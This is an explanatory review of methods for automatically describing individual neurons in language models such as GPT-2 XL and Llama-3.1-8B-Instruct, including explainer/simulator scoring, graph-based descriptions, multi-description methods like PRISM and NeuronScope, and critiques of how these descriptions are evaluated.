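The real activations and the predictions from "deadlines for submissions" both average 3. The products of their deviations from that average add up to 70, and the squared deviations add up to 70 for the real activations and 88 for the predictions, so r = 70 / √(70 × 88) = 0.89. For "names of months" the same calculation gives 30 / √(70 × 87.5) = 0.38, because that description correctly predicts the activation on "September" but not the stronger activation on "due".

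Halving all the predictions for "deadlines for submissions" would leave its score at 0.89, because the score measures whether a description predicts where a neuron is more or less active, regardless of the absolute size of the activations. In practice, a score covers many excerpts. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample might contain hardly any strong activations. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts.

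They devised a second score based on the neuron's effect on the output. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give it as

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

Here D(simulated) is how much the subject model's next-token probabilities change when the simulator's predictions replace the neuron's real activations, and D(mean) is how much they change when the neuron's average activation replaces them. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions that do no better than the average activation. Computing this score takes a lot of processing, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, because a description could help the simulator through wording that makes no sense to people.

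### Results for GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023).

Most of the descriptions scored poorly, and the average score was 0.151. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had scores of at least 0.8, and that most of these were not very interesting. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* reports 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, with scores above 0.7.

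A low score can mean that GPT-4 missed a pattern or that the neuron has no pattern a short sentence could express. Bills and colleagues found some evidence for both. Some of the failures were due to GPT-4's explanations, since people wrote better ones, and scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation using the neuron's activations on them.

The researchers also tried describing other directions in the same activation space. Starting from random directions in layer 10, they alternated between having GPT-4 explain each direction and adjusting the direction to better fit the explanation. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Much of this gain is unsurprising because the search optimised the score directly. Still, the same explainer and simulator could reach high scores when the direction was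 easier to describe, as one would expect if many neurons are polysemantic.

A description with a high score can still be poor. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports high error rates and little or no causal effect even for the most confident descriptions in this set.

### Simpler prompts, and graphs in place of sentences

Bills and colleagues gave the explainer each excerpt as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation. Lee and colleagues argued that this format was wasteful and hard to read. They tried showing the plain text instead, either followed by a list of the most active tokens or with square brackets around those tokens. The version with a list cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959.

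The simpler prompt also improved the descriptions from GPT-3.5, the weaker of the two explainers. Its average score on random GPT-2 XL neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, and in a blind comparison by five raters, who were all authors on the paper, the average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4, the differences in score were not significant, so the simpler prompt saved money with both models but improved the descriptions only with GPT-3.5. GPT-4's score of about 0.12 on random neurons also suggests that the prompt format had not been the main obstacle to describing neurons in GPT-2 XL.

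*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron with a small program instead of a sentence. For each exemplar, the method finds the token with the highest activation and removes as much of the preceding text as it can while keeping at least half of that activation. It then masks the remaining tokens one at a time to find which ones matter, and uses a small language model to suggest substitutes for them. It keeps the substitutes that preserve at least half of the activation. It merges the original and substituted sequences into a graph in which each path gives the necessary context followed by an activating token.

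Such a graph predicts activations by matching tokens, so it needs no simulator. Foote and colleagues tested it on a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer and an activation function designed to make neurons more monosemantic. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half of its maximum. In the first layer, 67% of the predicted firings were real, and the graphs predicted 84% of the real firings. In the last layer, the figures were 38% and 68%. Neurons in later layers respond to more abstract patterns and depend on longer contexts, and a graph built from ten exemplars can't include every wording of an abstract idea.

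Graphs have some advantages over sentences. When a neuron is polysemantic, its graph often falls into separate pieces. One neuron's graph had three, for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on the English "a fun, over the top". Graphs are also easy to search. Foote and colleagues looked for graphs in which the same token appeared as both context and trigger, and found a neuron that responds to repeated sequences of almost any kind. This neuron would be hard to find by reading exemplars, since its triggers have nothing in common except the repetition. Building graphs for the whole model took about 48 hours on one inexpensive GPU. But the method matches exact tokens, and Foote and colleagues expected the problem with later layers to become worse in larger models. The main line of work has continued to describe neurons in sentences.

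### Every neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, applied the explainer and simulator method to a chat model in October 2024. To show what the neurons do in conversation as well as in ordinary prose, they used all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, about a million conversations between people and chatbots, and 10 billion tokens of web text from the FineWeb dataset. They kept only the first 95 tokens of each conversation, including the same 30-token opening that they put before the web excerpts. The conversation exemplars therefore show only how conversations begin, and would rarely show what activates a neuron that responds mainly to something late in a long exchange.

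The researchers divided the texts into three equal parts, each with as many chats as web excerpts. They used one part as a source of exemplars for writing descriptions, another to choose among the descriptions, and the third for final tests. Within each part, they ranked the excerpts by their most extreme activation at any token, separately for each neuron's positive and negative activations. Collecting the exemplars takes about 64 hours on two A100 GPUs, according to Transluce's *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, the guide to the released code. The exemplar files take up 427 gigabytes.

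The explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. It received 10 to 20 exemplars for one polarity, with double curly brackets around the most active tokens, and one solved example from a set of artificial neurons built by Bills and colleagues. Adding more solved examples or asking the model to reason step by step lowered the scores. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes made the candidate descriptions less varied. Variety mattered because their most effective improvement was to ask for many descriptions of the same neuron and keep the best.

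### Competing descriptions of L31/N8883

The positive side of neuron 8,883 in the last layer shows how much the candidates can differ. Its exemplars include a legal notice in capitals telling shareholders what they "WILL BE ABLE TO OBTAIN", a bug report with the status "NOTABUG", an Italian sentence about black holes containing the word "stabilito", and a Russian sentence about sets of data, "наборов". The texts have no subject in common. Choi and colleagues published five of the explainer's attempts with their scores:

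| Candidate description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Specific delimited terms, especially technical ones | 0.04 |
| Terms from technical or official documents | 0.01 |

The best candidate describes spelling, and it covers the Russian word because "наб" contains the Cyrillic counterparts of a and b. The suggestion about stability is an understandable mistake for a reader looking for meaning in "stabilito". "Delimited terms" apparently refers to the brackets in the prompt, which have nothing to do with the neuron. Even the best candidate is untidy, since its full list also includes "aty" and "EB".

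An attempt drawn at random from these five would score 0.25 on average, the better of two 0.45, and the best of three 0.61. The explainer could find the pattern, but not reliably, and only the scoring step could identify the successful attempt.

Choi and colleagues found that, over 2,000 neurons, the average score of the best candidate description followed a power law in the number of candidates, rising steeply at first and then gradually approaching a ceiling. A curve fitted to the averages for 1 to 25 candidates correctly predicted those for 26 to 50. For the final database they used 25 candidates per polarity, or about 22.9 million descriptions for the whole model.

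### Training the simulator and the explainer

Choi and colleagues needed a faster simulator to score millions of candidate descriptions. The original method required a large model and a long prompt in which every token had a placeholder for its activation. They instead trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to read a description followed by plain text and output an activation level from 0 to 10 at each token.

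No large collection of accurate descriptions existed to train the simulator on, so they worked in two stages. They trained a first simulator on randomly chosen candidate descriptions of 2,109 neurons, though many of these descriptions must have been poor. They then sampled 2,000 new neurons, used the first simulator to select the best candidate for each polarity, and trained a second simulator on the selected descriptions, so any bias peculiar to the first simulator could pass to the second. The second simulator produced all the scores in the database.

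For each candidate, the simulator predicted activations on 25 excerpts that the explainer had not seen. Twenty were the excerpts from the validation texts that activated the neuron most strongly, and five were random. The researchers pooled all the tokens, up to 2,375, and computed one correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Choi and colleagues improved the explainer by distillation, which means training a model on selected outputs of another model or of its own earlier version. For 2,000 neurons, they had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidates per polarity, then trained it to produce the winning candidate directly. Fifty attempts by the trained version worked about as well as 150 by the original. A further round of distillation produced an explainer based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that scored slightly higher. They released this explainer but used the trained GPT-4o-mini to write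 the database, because they could obtain descriptions from it more efficiently.

Writing the descriptions cost $15,951 in GPT-4o-mini fees, and scoring them took 2,891 GPU-hours, which cost $5,174. The total is about $21,100, or $0.046 per neuron and $0.023 per polarity. This excludes collecting the exemplars. Transluce's guide implies that collecting them takes 128 GPU-hours, which would add about $230 at the same hourly price.

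### How well the descriptions score

Four people first described a few neurons each, to provide a human comparison. The most consistently successful of them, an author of the study, then described one polarity of each of 100 random neurons. This expert saw the same exemplars as the explainer and could test drafts on the simulator and revise them. On the final test texts, the machine-written descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The machine-written description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

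The simulator had learned from machine-written descriptions, so their style might have given them an advantage. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model without special training for the task. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the machine-written descriptions did better on 65 neurons. Their lead was smaller but still statistically significant (p = 0.02).

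The result shows only that one expert working quickly did no better than the automatic method by these measures. The expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron, while the automatic method had 25 attempts, and choosing the best of 25 can raise the score considerably, as L31/N8883 shows. Matching a human also does not mean that the descriptions are accurate. Predictions with a correlation of 0.61 account for about 37% of the variance in the activations, and those with a correlation of 0.38 account for about 14%. Both correlations came from the same descriptions, so much of the score depends on the simulator.

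For this reason, comparing 0.61 with the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL doesn't measure progress. The subject model, the texts and the simulator all differ. Choi and colleagues' own tests are better evidence that their changes helped, because the older prompt format scored lower when the other conditions were equal.

Average scores also vary with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they fall from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rise again. In GPT-2 XL and the small model that Foote and colleagues studied, they mostly fell towards the later layers. The dip in Llama also appeared with two other explainers, so it isn't specific to one explainer, although the same simulator scored all three.

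In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, 30 and 31, the scores form two peaks, so the average for such a layer describes few of its neurons well. Choi and colleagues don't explain the split. These layers may mix neurons that have a single recognisable trigger with neurons that don't, but the scores alone can't distinguish a polysemantic neuron from one whose single trigger is hard to put into words.

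### What the scoring leaves out

Twenty of the 25 scoring excerpts are ones that activate the neuron most strongly, which favours descriptions that are too broad. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions only the word "stop" would fit all 20 top excerpts, and the five random ones might contain just one "stop" that doesn't activate the unit. The score would then be about 0.98, assuming one full-strength activation in each top excerpt and none elsewhere. The same description would score about 0.32 on ordinary text in which only one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "won't".

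The exemplars also leave out moderate activations, which can matter. Choi and colleagues note that neurons with a large estimated influence on an answer often activate below the range used to select exemplars. While using the database to examine the model's answers, they found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible, and they suggest superposition as a possible cause. A description based on a neuron's strongest activations can therefore be correct about those activations but mislead someone who wants to know why the neuron was active in a particular conversation.

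A gated neuron's activation can be positive when both of its readings are negative, as well as when both are positive. Activations from two negative readings are usually small, so the texts that produce them rarely appear in a list of the strongest activations. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) collected exemplars for all four combinations of signs in OLMo-7B-0424, a base model. The output vector of one neuron in the last layer promotes the word "again". Its strongest positive activations came when both readings were positive, and those texts had no obvious pattern. When both readings were negative, which happened on 17% of tokens, the strongest activations came where "again" was a plausible next word, for example after "once". Listing only the most extreme positive and negative activations would have missed this pattern. However, this is only one neuron, and nobody has counted how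 many neurons in a chat model behave the same way.

The brackets in the explainer's prompt mark where a neuron is active, but earlier tokens may have caused the activation. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradients to estimate how much each earlier token contributed to the activations of 128 random neurons per layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of the activation only in the first three layers. In deeper layers, the explainer has to infer which of the many earlier words mattered. Foote and colleagues' method tests which words matter by removing them, a step that the faster pipeline omits.

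A trained simulator may also learn associations between wording and activations that no human reader would make, and best-of-25 selection then favours descriptions that score well because of them. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose training a simulator on human predictions. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, extend the objection to simulators in general, since a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the description.

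The test with an untrained simulator reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. One published comparison shows how sensitive the score is. For a neuron that responds to the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward, the machine's description and the expert's both name that subject and list typical terms, but they scored 0.83 and 0.74 respectively. This gap is larger than the average gap between machine and expert, yet a person using the database would learn much the same from either description.

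The descriptions also cover only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the model's output. Determining that effect requires examining the neuron's weights or intervening on it.

### Other chat models

No comparable public database seems to exist for the neurons of another chat model. Feldhus and Kopf's October 2025 survey lists studies that describe neurons in only four language models: GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Two resources cover other models, but both are for base models and neither includes descriptions. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons* provides 32 excerpts for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3-8B. Gerstner and Schütze's dataset for OLMo-7B-0424 contains activation statistics and the positions of the strongest examples.

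Larger collections of labels exist for chat models, but they describe learned features rather than neurons. For example, Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* announced labels for the units of a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Neuronpedia has since labelled MLP neurons in a small model trained only on Python code, with separate labels for positive and negative activations. Explainers intended for general text had produced useless labels for that model, such as "snippets of code", so Neuronpedia wrote a new explainer for Python.

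Transluce's code is public, but using it on a chat model with a different tokenizer would require training a new simulator. The simulator predicts one activation for each token, so it must divide text into tokens exactly as the subject model does. Later, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained a simulator in the same way but used it to describe directions in the residual stream instead of neurons.

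Researchers still use the 2024 descriptions. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses them to sort the neurons that are active when the model processes moral questions. It treats the descriptions as labels for that activity and does not take a mention of morality as proof that a neuron performs moral reasoning. The individual descriptions had not been checked on the study's own prompts.

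Instead of building a complete database, researchers can describe only the units that matter for one answer. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) did this for Gemma-2-2B in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, mostly with learned features but in one comparison with MLP neurons. GPT-5 mini read five exemplars for each unit, along with the tokens that the unit promotes or suppresses, and wrote one description. It then grouped the descriptions by topic. For the 40 to 80 most influential units behind an answer, this cost about five cents in total, roughly the price of describing a single neuron in the Llama database. However, the cheaper procedure lacks the safeguards that Choi and colleagues relied on, since it doesn't generate rival descriptions of a unit or use a simulator to choose among them.

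## Tests of neuron descriptions, and methods that allow several meanings

A high simulation score means a description predicts a neuron's activations on one set of texts. The same description may fail on other texts or misrepresent how the neuron affects the model's output. Several studies have looked for such failures, and some newer methods give each neuron more than one description to address them.

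### One unit, three apparent meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older language model that turns sentences into vectors and doesn't write text. For each of several collections of text, they found the sentences that most activated a unit and looked for a shared pattern. The top sentences from one collection often suggested a single simple idea, but those from another collection suggested a different one. Unit 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each of three collections, and units averaged about 2.5 patterns each.

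These units were coordinates of BERT's final sentence vector, so the figures don't apply to MLP neurons, but the warning about method does. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to the texts, since any common text collection covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. They found the same effect for linear combinations of units, so choosing other directions didn't solve the problem.

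One response to the illusion is to draw texts from several sources. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that its results may avoid the illusion because its texts come from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of prompts draws on at least two of them. The study also looks only at neurons that promote a particular next token, which should behave more consistently than others. It acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text. Choi and colleagues also mixed sources, combining chats with web pages for their Llama database.

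Mixing helps only when all the different meanings reach the top of the ranking. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on legal notices and 6 on recipes. If the collection contains enough legal notices, they will fill the list of exemplars, no matter how many recipes the collection contains.

### False positives, false negatives and swapped activations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested 300 of GPT-4's best descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, sampled from the roughly 1,700 that, by its count, had a simulation score of at least 0.8.

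The researchers treated each description as a prediction that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence. If the neuron's activation on the word or phrase was not above zero, they counted a false positive. They also searched a large collection of text for words on which the neuron was active, had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them, and counted those it didn't cover as false negatives. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

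On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the examples that fit its description (a precision of 0.64), and the description covered half of the examples on which the neuron was active (a recall of 0.50). The F1 score, which combines the two measures, averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so the original descriptions contained information about their neurons.

Both figures depend on the threshold of zero, which counts a barely positive activation as a full one. This probably makes the precision look better, and the recall worse, than they would be for strong activations alone. The simulation score also did not predict quality within this group, since its correlation with F1 was −0.1. But all 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, which left little room for a correlation.

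A description with such errors can still score highly because the scoring excerpts contain few counterexamples, as in the earlier example of "stop". Huang and colleagues consider a neuron that responds only to "2000" but whose description also mentions 2001. OpenAI's method used five top excerpts and five random ones. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%.

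Vague wording makes errors harder to detect. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Here, "related food items" could mean Italian dishes, pizza toppings or both, and the error rate would depend on the reading.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons had the effects that their descriptions suggested. One of their examples uses the prompt "The year after Y is". While the model processes the prompt with Y set to 2023, the researcher replaces a neuron's activation with the value it had when Y was 2000. If that neuron represents the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. They applied such swaps to groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, using tasks such as converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals.

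On most tasks, swapping the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions pointed to had about as much effect as swapping the same number of random neurons. Swapping neurons described as responding to numbers had a somewhat larger effect. The effects were much larger when the researchers ignored the descriptions and chose neurons by how well their activations matched the relevant words. In the first layer, swapping the best-matching 20% of neurons produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. So the layer contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the descriptions did not identify them well. Even this selection involved hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

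These results are now mainly of historical interest, because they concern a base model from 2019, descriptions by the first version of the automated method, and a scoring procedure that used only ten excerpts. They still show why testing what activates a neuron can't replace testing what it affects, but they don't give error rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### What triggers a neuron and what the neuron does

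The texts that activate a neuron and the tokens that its output vector promotes can concern different subjects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a unit that activates on sentences about competition in business and finance and promotes words about war. Its description would mention business if based on the activating texts, and war if based on the promoted tokens. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

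The study compared three ways of collecting evidence about a unit. In each case, GPT-4o mini turned the evidence into a description.

- **Top activations.** The explainer reads the five excerpts that activate the unit most.
- **Vocabulary projection.** The researchers multiply the unit's output vector, after normalisation, by the unembedding matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the explainer reads the 50 highest and the 50 lowest tokens.
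- **Change in output.** The researchers fix the unit at a high activation while the model processes 32 random passages, and record how the score of each possible next token changes. The explainer reads the 20 tokens whose scores rise most and the 20 whose scores fall most.

Vocabulary projection and fixing the activation don't require searching a large collection of text. Vocabulary projection takes one matrix multiplication, but it covers only the direct path from the unit to the output. Fixing the activation also captures effects that pass through later layers.

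Two tests then measured the quality of the descriptions. In the input-based test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to its description and five that should not. The researchers took the unit's highest activation in each sentence, and the description passed if the average for the first five was higher than the average for the other five. An irrelevant description should pass about half the time.

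For the output-based test, the researchers held the unit at four strengths while the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". They did the same with two other randomly chosen units. GPT-4o mini then read the description and the three sets of texts and had to pick the set that matched. Guessing would succeed one time in three.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 80 MLP neurons from each of the 32 layers, 2,560 in total. They also included the descriptions from the Transluce database.

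| Evidence behind the description | Passed the input-based test |
|---|---|
| Top activations, one attempt | 85.6% |
| Top activations, best of 25 (Transluce) | 89.8% |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2% |
| Change in output | 74.0% |
| All three kinds of evidence together | 86.2% |

The order reversed on the output-based test, where both output-based methods did better than the descriptions from top activations, including Transluce's. Across the models and kinds of unit studied, the gap on either test sometimes reached 15 to 30 percentage points. Concatenating the three finished descriptions gave the best results on the output-based test.

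Even the better results on that test were low. Units in MLP layers, a group that includes the Llama neurons, passed only 45 to 50% of the time, compared with about 66% for units in the residual stream. If the judge guesses whenever it sees no match, a pass rate of 45 to 50% means that it actually recognised the effect of about 18 to 25% of the units. By the same reasoning, Transluce's 89.8% on the input-based test corresponds to about 80% of neurons. It is therefore much easier to say something true about what triggers a neuron in this chat model than to describe the neuron so that a reader can recognise its effect.

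The low output scores don't all reflect bad descriptions. A single MLP neuron changes the residual stream only slightly, so its effect may barely show in the texts, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this test as fairly noisy. The input-based test, by contrast, is too lenient, because a description can pass by any margin, even if it fits only a small part of what activates the neuron.

The study did not distinguish between concepts that a unit promotes and concepts that it suppresses. In Llama's gated neurons, promoted and suppressed concepts swap when the activation changes sign, so a description of a neuron's effect also needs to say which sign it applies to.

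Output-based descriptions can still reveal triggers that a text collection missed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B that Neuronpedia had classified as dead because no text had activated them. They built prompts from the tokens each feature promoted or suppressed, along with sentences based on its output-based descriptions. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. This is direct evidence of the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues raised, but it comes from learned features, not neurons.

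### Five descriptions for every neuron

All these methods give each neuron a single description. If the neuron is polysemantic, that description has to name one meaning and omit the rest, or be so general that it covers them all. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRISM, a method that describes each neuron with several descriptions.

1. Cut web text into excerpts of 512 tokens and average the neuron's activation over each excerpt.
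2. Take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of these averages.
3. Convert each excerpt into a vector with a separate model that places texts of similar meaning close together.
4. Divide the vectors into five clusters.
5. Show Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster and ask for a short description of what they share.

Sampling from the whole top 1% addresses the problem of the legal notices and recipes, because a somewhat weaker trigger can still form its own cluster. But the method is set to produce five descriptions for every neuron, even one with a single meaning. To distinguish such neurons from those with several meanings, the researchers convert the five descriptions into vectors and compute the average similarity between pairs. A high average suggests that the neuron has one meaning.

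By this measure, neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL responds to a diverse mixture of concepts, although it was on an earlier list of possibly monosemantic neurons. Seven people labelled the clusters for eight units and rated how coherent the labels were. Their ratings mostly agreed with PRISM's measure. For one polysemantic neuron in GPT-2 XL, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38.

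To test a description, the researchers have Gemini write ten texts that include the described concept, then compare the neuron's average activation on these with that on 1,000 unrelated texts. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen concept text activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen unrelated one. A useless description should score about 0.5. The test covered 60 neurons in each of two models, 20 from each of three layers. As a control, the preprint of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* also tested GPT-2 XL neurons against descriptions of other neurons.

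| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, one per neuron | 0.64 | not available |
| Transluce, one per neuron | not available | 0.59 |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues, one per neuron | not available | 0.55 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Descriptions of other neurons, average of five | 0.52 | not reported |
| Descriptions of other neurons, best of five | 0.65 | not reported |

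Kopf and colleagues emphasise the score for the best of five descriptions, which is higher than the score for any one description alone in both models. That comparison is misleading, because the best of five descriptions unrelated to the neuron scores 0.65 (last row), as high as OpenAI's description of the neuron itself.

Much of this advantage comes from chance. With only ten concept texts, the score of a useless description varies with a standard deviation of about 0.09, even if the texts are independent. The highest of five such scores would average about 0.61. Choi and colleagues also selected the best of many candidates, but they tested the selected one on fresh texts. PRISM's best description is the one that scores highest on the same texts used to report the result.

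A fairer comparison for GPT-2 XL is between the best of five real descriptions, which scores 0.85, and the best of five random ones, which scores 0.65. The real descriptions clearly do better. All five real descriptions average 0.65, so the four below the best average 0.60, which suggests they also contain some information.

The evidence for Llama is much weaker. The average score is 0.52, and its confidence interval, 0.48 to 0.55, includes 0.5, the score of a useless description. The best description scores 0.71, so the other four average about 0.47. The best one may still be correct for many neurons, but without the random control for this model it is impossible to say how much of the 0.71 is due to choosing the best of five.

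This also affects the count of meanings. In Llama, a neuron's five descriptions were often hardly more alike than five descriptions taken from different neurons. The neurons could be extremely polysemantic, or most of the descriptions could be wrong, which would also make them differ from one another. Scores near 0.5 make the second explanation hard to dismiss.

One reason PRISM might struggle with neurons that respond to particular words is that it averages activations over 512 tokens. If a neuron reaches 10 on one word and is at zero everywhere else, its average is 0.02, which small fluctuations on other tokens can easily hide. This may partly explain why Transluce's descriptions score only 0.59 here but pass the input-based test 89.8% of the time, since that test uses the highest activation in a short sentence.

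The other reason is that the clustering groups excerpts by subject. It would put the exemplars of L31/N8883+, the neuron that responds to fragments such as "ab", in separate groups, even though one spelling pattern explains them all. A neuron with one trigger can therefore look polysemantic because its exemplars cover a variety of subjects.

Changing the number of clusters doesn't settle how many meanings a neuron has. When Kopf and colleagues used more clusters, the best description improved but the average one got worse. They interpret this as a trade-off, in which more clusters capture finer patterns but also split coherent ones. However, having more descriptions to choose from would also raise the best score by chance. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues criticise methods that fix the number of clusters in advance and propose a more general form of clustering.

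### Splitting L5/N8893 into six

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also does not fix the number of descriptions for a neuron. It starts with explanations of the neuron's top texts and clusters the claims in those explanations rather than the texts.

1. GPT-4o reads exemplars from LMSYS-Chat-1M and FineWeb, the sources that Choi and colleagues used, and writes broad explanations that keep every plausible cue.
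2. GPT-4o splits these into separate conditions, each in a sentence of its own.
3. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording. It decides how many groups there are, and the condition closest to the centre of a group represents it.
4. GPT-4o revises each representative for up to five rounds. In each round it writes eight versions, a simulator scores them against the neuron's real activations, and the best one goes forward.

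Liu and colleagues applied this to 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models.

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The ranges are over layers, and the scores are correlations, as in the explainer and simulator method. Revision raised the scores in every layer, by about 0.05 in Llama and by 0.06 to 0.10 in the other two models. If the reported scores come from the same texts that guided the revision, some of this gain comes from choosing among up to 40 versions.

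The comparison doesn't test whether several descriptions are better than one, because the baseline is the same method without the revision step and has the same number of descriptions. Liu and colleagues print some of their descriptions next to ones from Choi and colleagues' method, but without scores. They chose the 200 neurons in each layer that were active most often, so the averages may not apply to more selective neurons.

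One of their worked examples, neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, shows what happens at each stage.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Broad explanations | Mentions of calculation; the start of a comment or a line of code; incomplete or faulty code |
| Separate conditions | 16 sentences, for example about the word "Compute", the symbol "#", and comments at the start of a line |
| Final descriptions | (a) isolated symbols such as "#", or empty or oddly placed double curly brackets; (b) "+" marking an added line in a record of code changes; (c) "#" at the start of a Python comment; (d) code with errors; (e) unfinished code; (f) the first character of a comment line |

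The six descriptions are clearer than the original paragraphs, and a researcher could test each one. But they don't give six separate meanings. Descriptions (c) and (f) are nearly the same, since a Python comment on its own line begins with "#". Broken code and unfinished code, (d) and (e), also overlap. In a diff, the "+" that marks an added line comes at the start of that line, so (b), (c) and (f) could all have a single trigger, a symbol that opens a line of code.

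The curly brackets in (a) are probably an artefact. The broad explanations show double curly brackets around the active tokens in the exemplars, and GPT-4o appears to have mistaken these markers for part of the text. A similar error occurred in one of the failed candidates for L31/N8883. In (a), the error remained through every step, including the revision.

The first broad explanation was about calculation, as were two of the 16 conditions, but none of the final six is. The published example doesn't show whether the method rightly removed a mistake or the clustering discarded a real meaning.

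A few short texts could help decide whether the neuron needs more than one description. The researcher could put "#" at the start of a line and in the middle of one, "+" in a sum and in a list of code changes, and "compute" in ordinary prose. If the neuron is active only on the symbols that open a line, one description is enough. If it also responds to "compute" in prose, the final list is missing a meaning.

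The descriptions of L5/N12085 show the same problem more clearly. According to the single description from Choi and colleagues' method, the neuron responds to certain American cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Stillwater, often near the name of a university or a state. NeuronScope gives three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is one of the university towns in the single description, so these are narrower and broader versions of one idea. They can't all be accurate, because a neuron that responds to every town in the world doesn't respond specifically to towns with institutions.

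Adding tools to the explainer may not be enough to solve this. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that 38% of the feature explanations from Delphi, an automated pipeline, failed. Some were factually wrong, and others misdescribed the feature's effect on the output. They built an agent that could form hypotheses, run experiments and revise its explanations, but its results only matched Delphi's. They ask whether this happened because the agent was too weak or because the scores have a ceiling.

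### Why more descriptions can score better

A longer list of descriptions covers more text, and this alone can improve some measures, such as recall. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 tokens in a sample. One description predicts activity on 50 tokens and is right about 40 of them, so its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. If we add four vague descriptions, each of which covers 200 other tokens and is right about 10, the list's recall rises to 80%. But the list now predicts activity on 850 tokens and is right about only 80, so its precision falls to about 9%.

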